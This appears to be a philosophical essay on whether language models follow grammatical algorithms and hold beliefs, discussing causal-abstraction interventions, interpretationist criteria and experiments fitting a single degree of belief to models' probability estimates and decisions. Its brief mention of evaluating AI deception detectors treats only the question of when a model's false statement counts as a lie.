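The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks calling something a real pattern is too modest a claim. Many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns, but linguists have traditionally treated a grammar as a hypothesis about an algorithm, a particular series of steps for building and changing representations. Millière argues that researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a network follows those steps.

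To test how a network handles subject-verb agreement, researchers could run it on "The key to the cabinets" and separately on "The keys to the cabinets". They would then take the activations they think hold the subject's number in the second run and copy them into the first. If they are right, the network should switch from "is" to "are". Copying the activations for the number of "cabinet" from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into the first run should change nothing. Success on many varied sentences would be evidence that the network uses the subject's number to choose the verb. Millière suggests that if researchers found that the network used some other procedure, linguists might have to reconsider what people do.

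Researchers using a flexible enough map can find an algorithm even in an untrained network, so Millière would allow only fairly simple maps and require them to work on unfamiliar inputs and new interventions. Futrell and Mahowald welcome this research but are less confident that it will show which algorithm is the real one. They also point out that brains are unlikely to contain circuits that carry out grammatical rules exactly, so if knowing a language required such a circuit, people probably would not know any language either.

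Linguists use a relation called c-command, which holds between positions in a sentence's syntax tree, to explain such things as which noun "herself" can refer to. In their original article, Futrell and Mahowald imagine a unit in a network that is positive exactly when one word c-commands another, but they say no real experiment would turn out so neatly. If researchers found no trace of c-command in a network, they might have used the wrong method, networks might manage without a relation that people need, or people might not need it either.

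Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BERT represents being a grammatical subject as a matter of degree. In BERT's activations, the subject of a passive verb, or of a verb without an object, is less clearly a subject than that of an active verb with an object.

But graded activations do not rule out a clean algorithm. The voltages in a calculator vary slightly, but its circuits treat everything above a certain level as 1. The same could be true of the network if its later parts do not respond to the differences in activation. To test this, researchers could copy the activations of a clear subject and of a doubtful one into the same sentence. If the verb changed equally reliably in both cases, the differences would be noise relative to Millière's algorithm. If the doubtful subject led to more wrong verbs, the linguists' rule would describe the network only approximately.

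### A model that follows a rule but cannot report it

In another commentary, Elliot Murphy and colleagues deny that language models have mastered syntax. One of their reasons is that models have accepted strings such as "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model may use one system to answer questions about grammar and another to write.

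Base models are trained only to predict text. The psychologist Gary Lupyan reports in his commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that researchers can work out from a base model's probabilities which sentences are grammatical, but that base models appear unable to give the answer when asked.

If we say that a base model believes a sentence is ungrammatical, we can correctly predict that it will give the sentence a lower probability than a well-matched grammatical one. But we will also wrongly predict that it can tell us the sentence is ungrammatical. It is therefore better to say only that the model follows the grammatical rule. People also follow rules they cannot state, such as the one that makes "big brown box" sound better than "brown big box", but they can usually say which of the two sounds wrong.

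### A behavioural criterion for belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This criterion is close to Dennett's intentional stance. It implies that a language model can have beliefs whatever its activations are like, and that two models with quite different internals can believe the same thing. It also implies that a model may have beliefs about some subjects and not others, because such prediction can work better for some subjects than for others.

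*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs according to almost all the theories it considers. One is dispositionalism, the view that believing something means having suitable tendencies in a wide range of actual and possible situations. Some versions include tendencies to have conscious experiences, and behavioural tests alone could not show that a model has beliefs in that sense, but narrower versions leave experience out.

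*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also favours a behavioural view over Fodor's requirement of a matching structure inside, but suggests that this view may be hard to apply to language models. Context changes what a model seems to believe far more easily than it does for people or animals. Models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a prompt describes an astronomer in the year 1400 and the model then writes that the Sun goes round the Earth, it could be lying, mistaken or acting. We cannot call the statement a lie unless we know what the model believes.

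### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the behavioural criterion into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases of each of three tasks: deciding from a patient's records whether to test for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a particular player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

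For each case, Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Some of the decisions came in three framings that should lead a rational agent to the same choice. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told to treat missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that pays two dollars for every dollar staked. In all three, the model should act only if the probability is above one third. A model that puts the probability at 60 per cent but turns down the bet gives up an average profit of 80 cents per dollar staked.

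They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Without restrictions this would be too easy, because a single number can encode any behaviour. Its first sixteen decimal digits, for instance, could simply list the sixteen answers. They therefore allowed only simple formulas in which a higher $z$ makes a model more likely to act. For a decision with threshold $\tau$, and leaving out a constant for any general tendency to act, the formula amounts to

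$$\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's decisions depend on its belief. The table gives some illustrative values for a threshold of one third.

| Degree of belief | Chance of acting if β = 3 | Chance of acting if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 41% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | 63% |

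The most capable models' decisions depended sharply on $z$, as they do when β is 3, while less capable models' decisions depended on it only weakly. To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. More complicated versions, with two numbers for each case or more flexible formulas, did not predict noticeably better.

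They also fitted the formula to two of the framings and used it to predict decisions in the third. It still predicted the most capable models' decisions well, so ascribing a belief to these models still works when the problem is rephrased. Its predictions for less capable models became much worse.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a model that contradicts itself in this way may sometimes base its answers on one number. Suppose that a model ranks patients in the same order under two framings, but tests those above 30 per cent in one and those above 70 per cent in the other. Its answers about a patient at 50 per cent contradict each other. An observer who has seen examples of both framings can learn the two thresholds and predict both answers, but cannot know which threshold the model will use under a new framing. The model seems to have a stable estimate but no stable way of acting on it,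 so it only partly meets the interpretationist's criterion.

Coherence of this kind is also not hard to achieve. A simple calculator that worked out each patient's risk and displayed it in sixteen formats would pass the test perfectly, but few people would say that it has beliefs about the patient. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do in such settings, and their results support this. To ascribe beliefs to a model in the richer way we ascribe them to Ella, we would have to connect the estimate with many other beliefs and with what the model does elsewhere.

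*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence among models' beliefs, and that two propositions with similar support can differ systematically in stability. On its main measure, differences in stability were associated with differences in how resilient the models' behaviour was. A single degree of belief therefore omits information that helps predict how a model will behave when its context changes.

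A model's beliefs can also change during a single answer. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then questioned several copies that continued from the same point, and found that its beliefs had shifted meaningfully during the reasoning. So it is sometimes more useful to ascribe a belief to one run of a model than to the model in general.

### When would internal structure matter?

Requiring every belief to have its own stored item would be too strong, as the example of the moon shows. A more plausible requirement is that some shared internal state underlies the different ways a model expresses a belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes relevant evidence. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models represent whether a statement is true roughly along a direction in their activations, and Kenneth Li and colleagues made models more truthful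 by changing activations along such a direction. These results suggest that models use general information about truth, but they do not show that all the answers about a particular patient depend on one state.

Two models could give equally coherent answers about kidney disease for different reasons. One might estimate the risk once and use that estimate for every prompt, whether it asks for a probability, a bet or a testing decision. The other might have learned a separate route for each kind of prompt, all accurate because they reflect the same medical facts. To tell the models apart, researchers could look for the estimate using only the prompts that ask for a probability, then copy the relevant activations from a run on a high-risk patient into runs on a low-risk one. The bets and testing decisions should then change too in the model with one estimate, but stay largely the same in the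 other.

This would show how each model works, but an interpretationist could say that both have the same belief. The internal difference would matter more if it predicted behaviour that the earlier answers did not. Suppose researchers teach both models that a drug damages the kidneys, using only questions about probability. If this also changed the bets of the model with a single shared estimate, but not those of the other model, we could have predicted that difference from the shared estimate but not from the sixteen answers. Slocum and colleagues, cited in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that further training can give models beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge but remain brittle if they contradict basic facts about the world. This gives some reason to look for such internal differences.

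An interpretationist could still reply that a failure to change the bets is just more behaviour, and shows that the model with separate routes never quite had the belief. But then the behavioural criterion depends on situations that nobody has tried yet, and looking inside the model may be the quickest way to learn about those. The evidence would favour a purely behavioural criterion if models with separate routes carried new information over to new framings as reliably as models with a shared estimate. Researchers would first have to check that their method can find a shared estimate in networks built to contain one, because a failed search proves little by itself.
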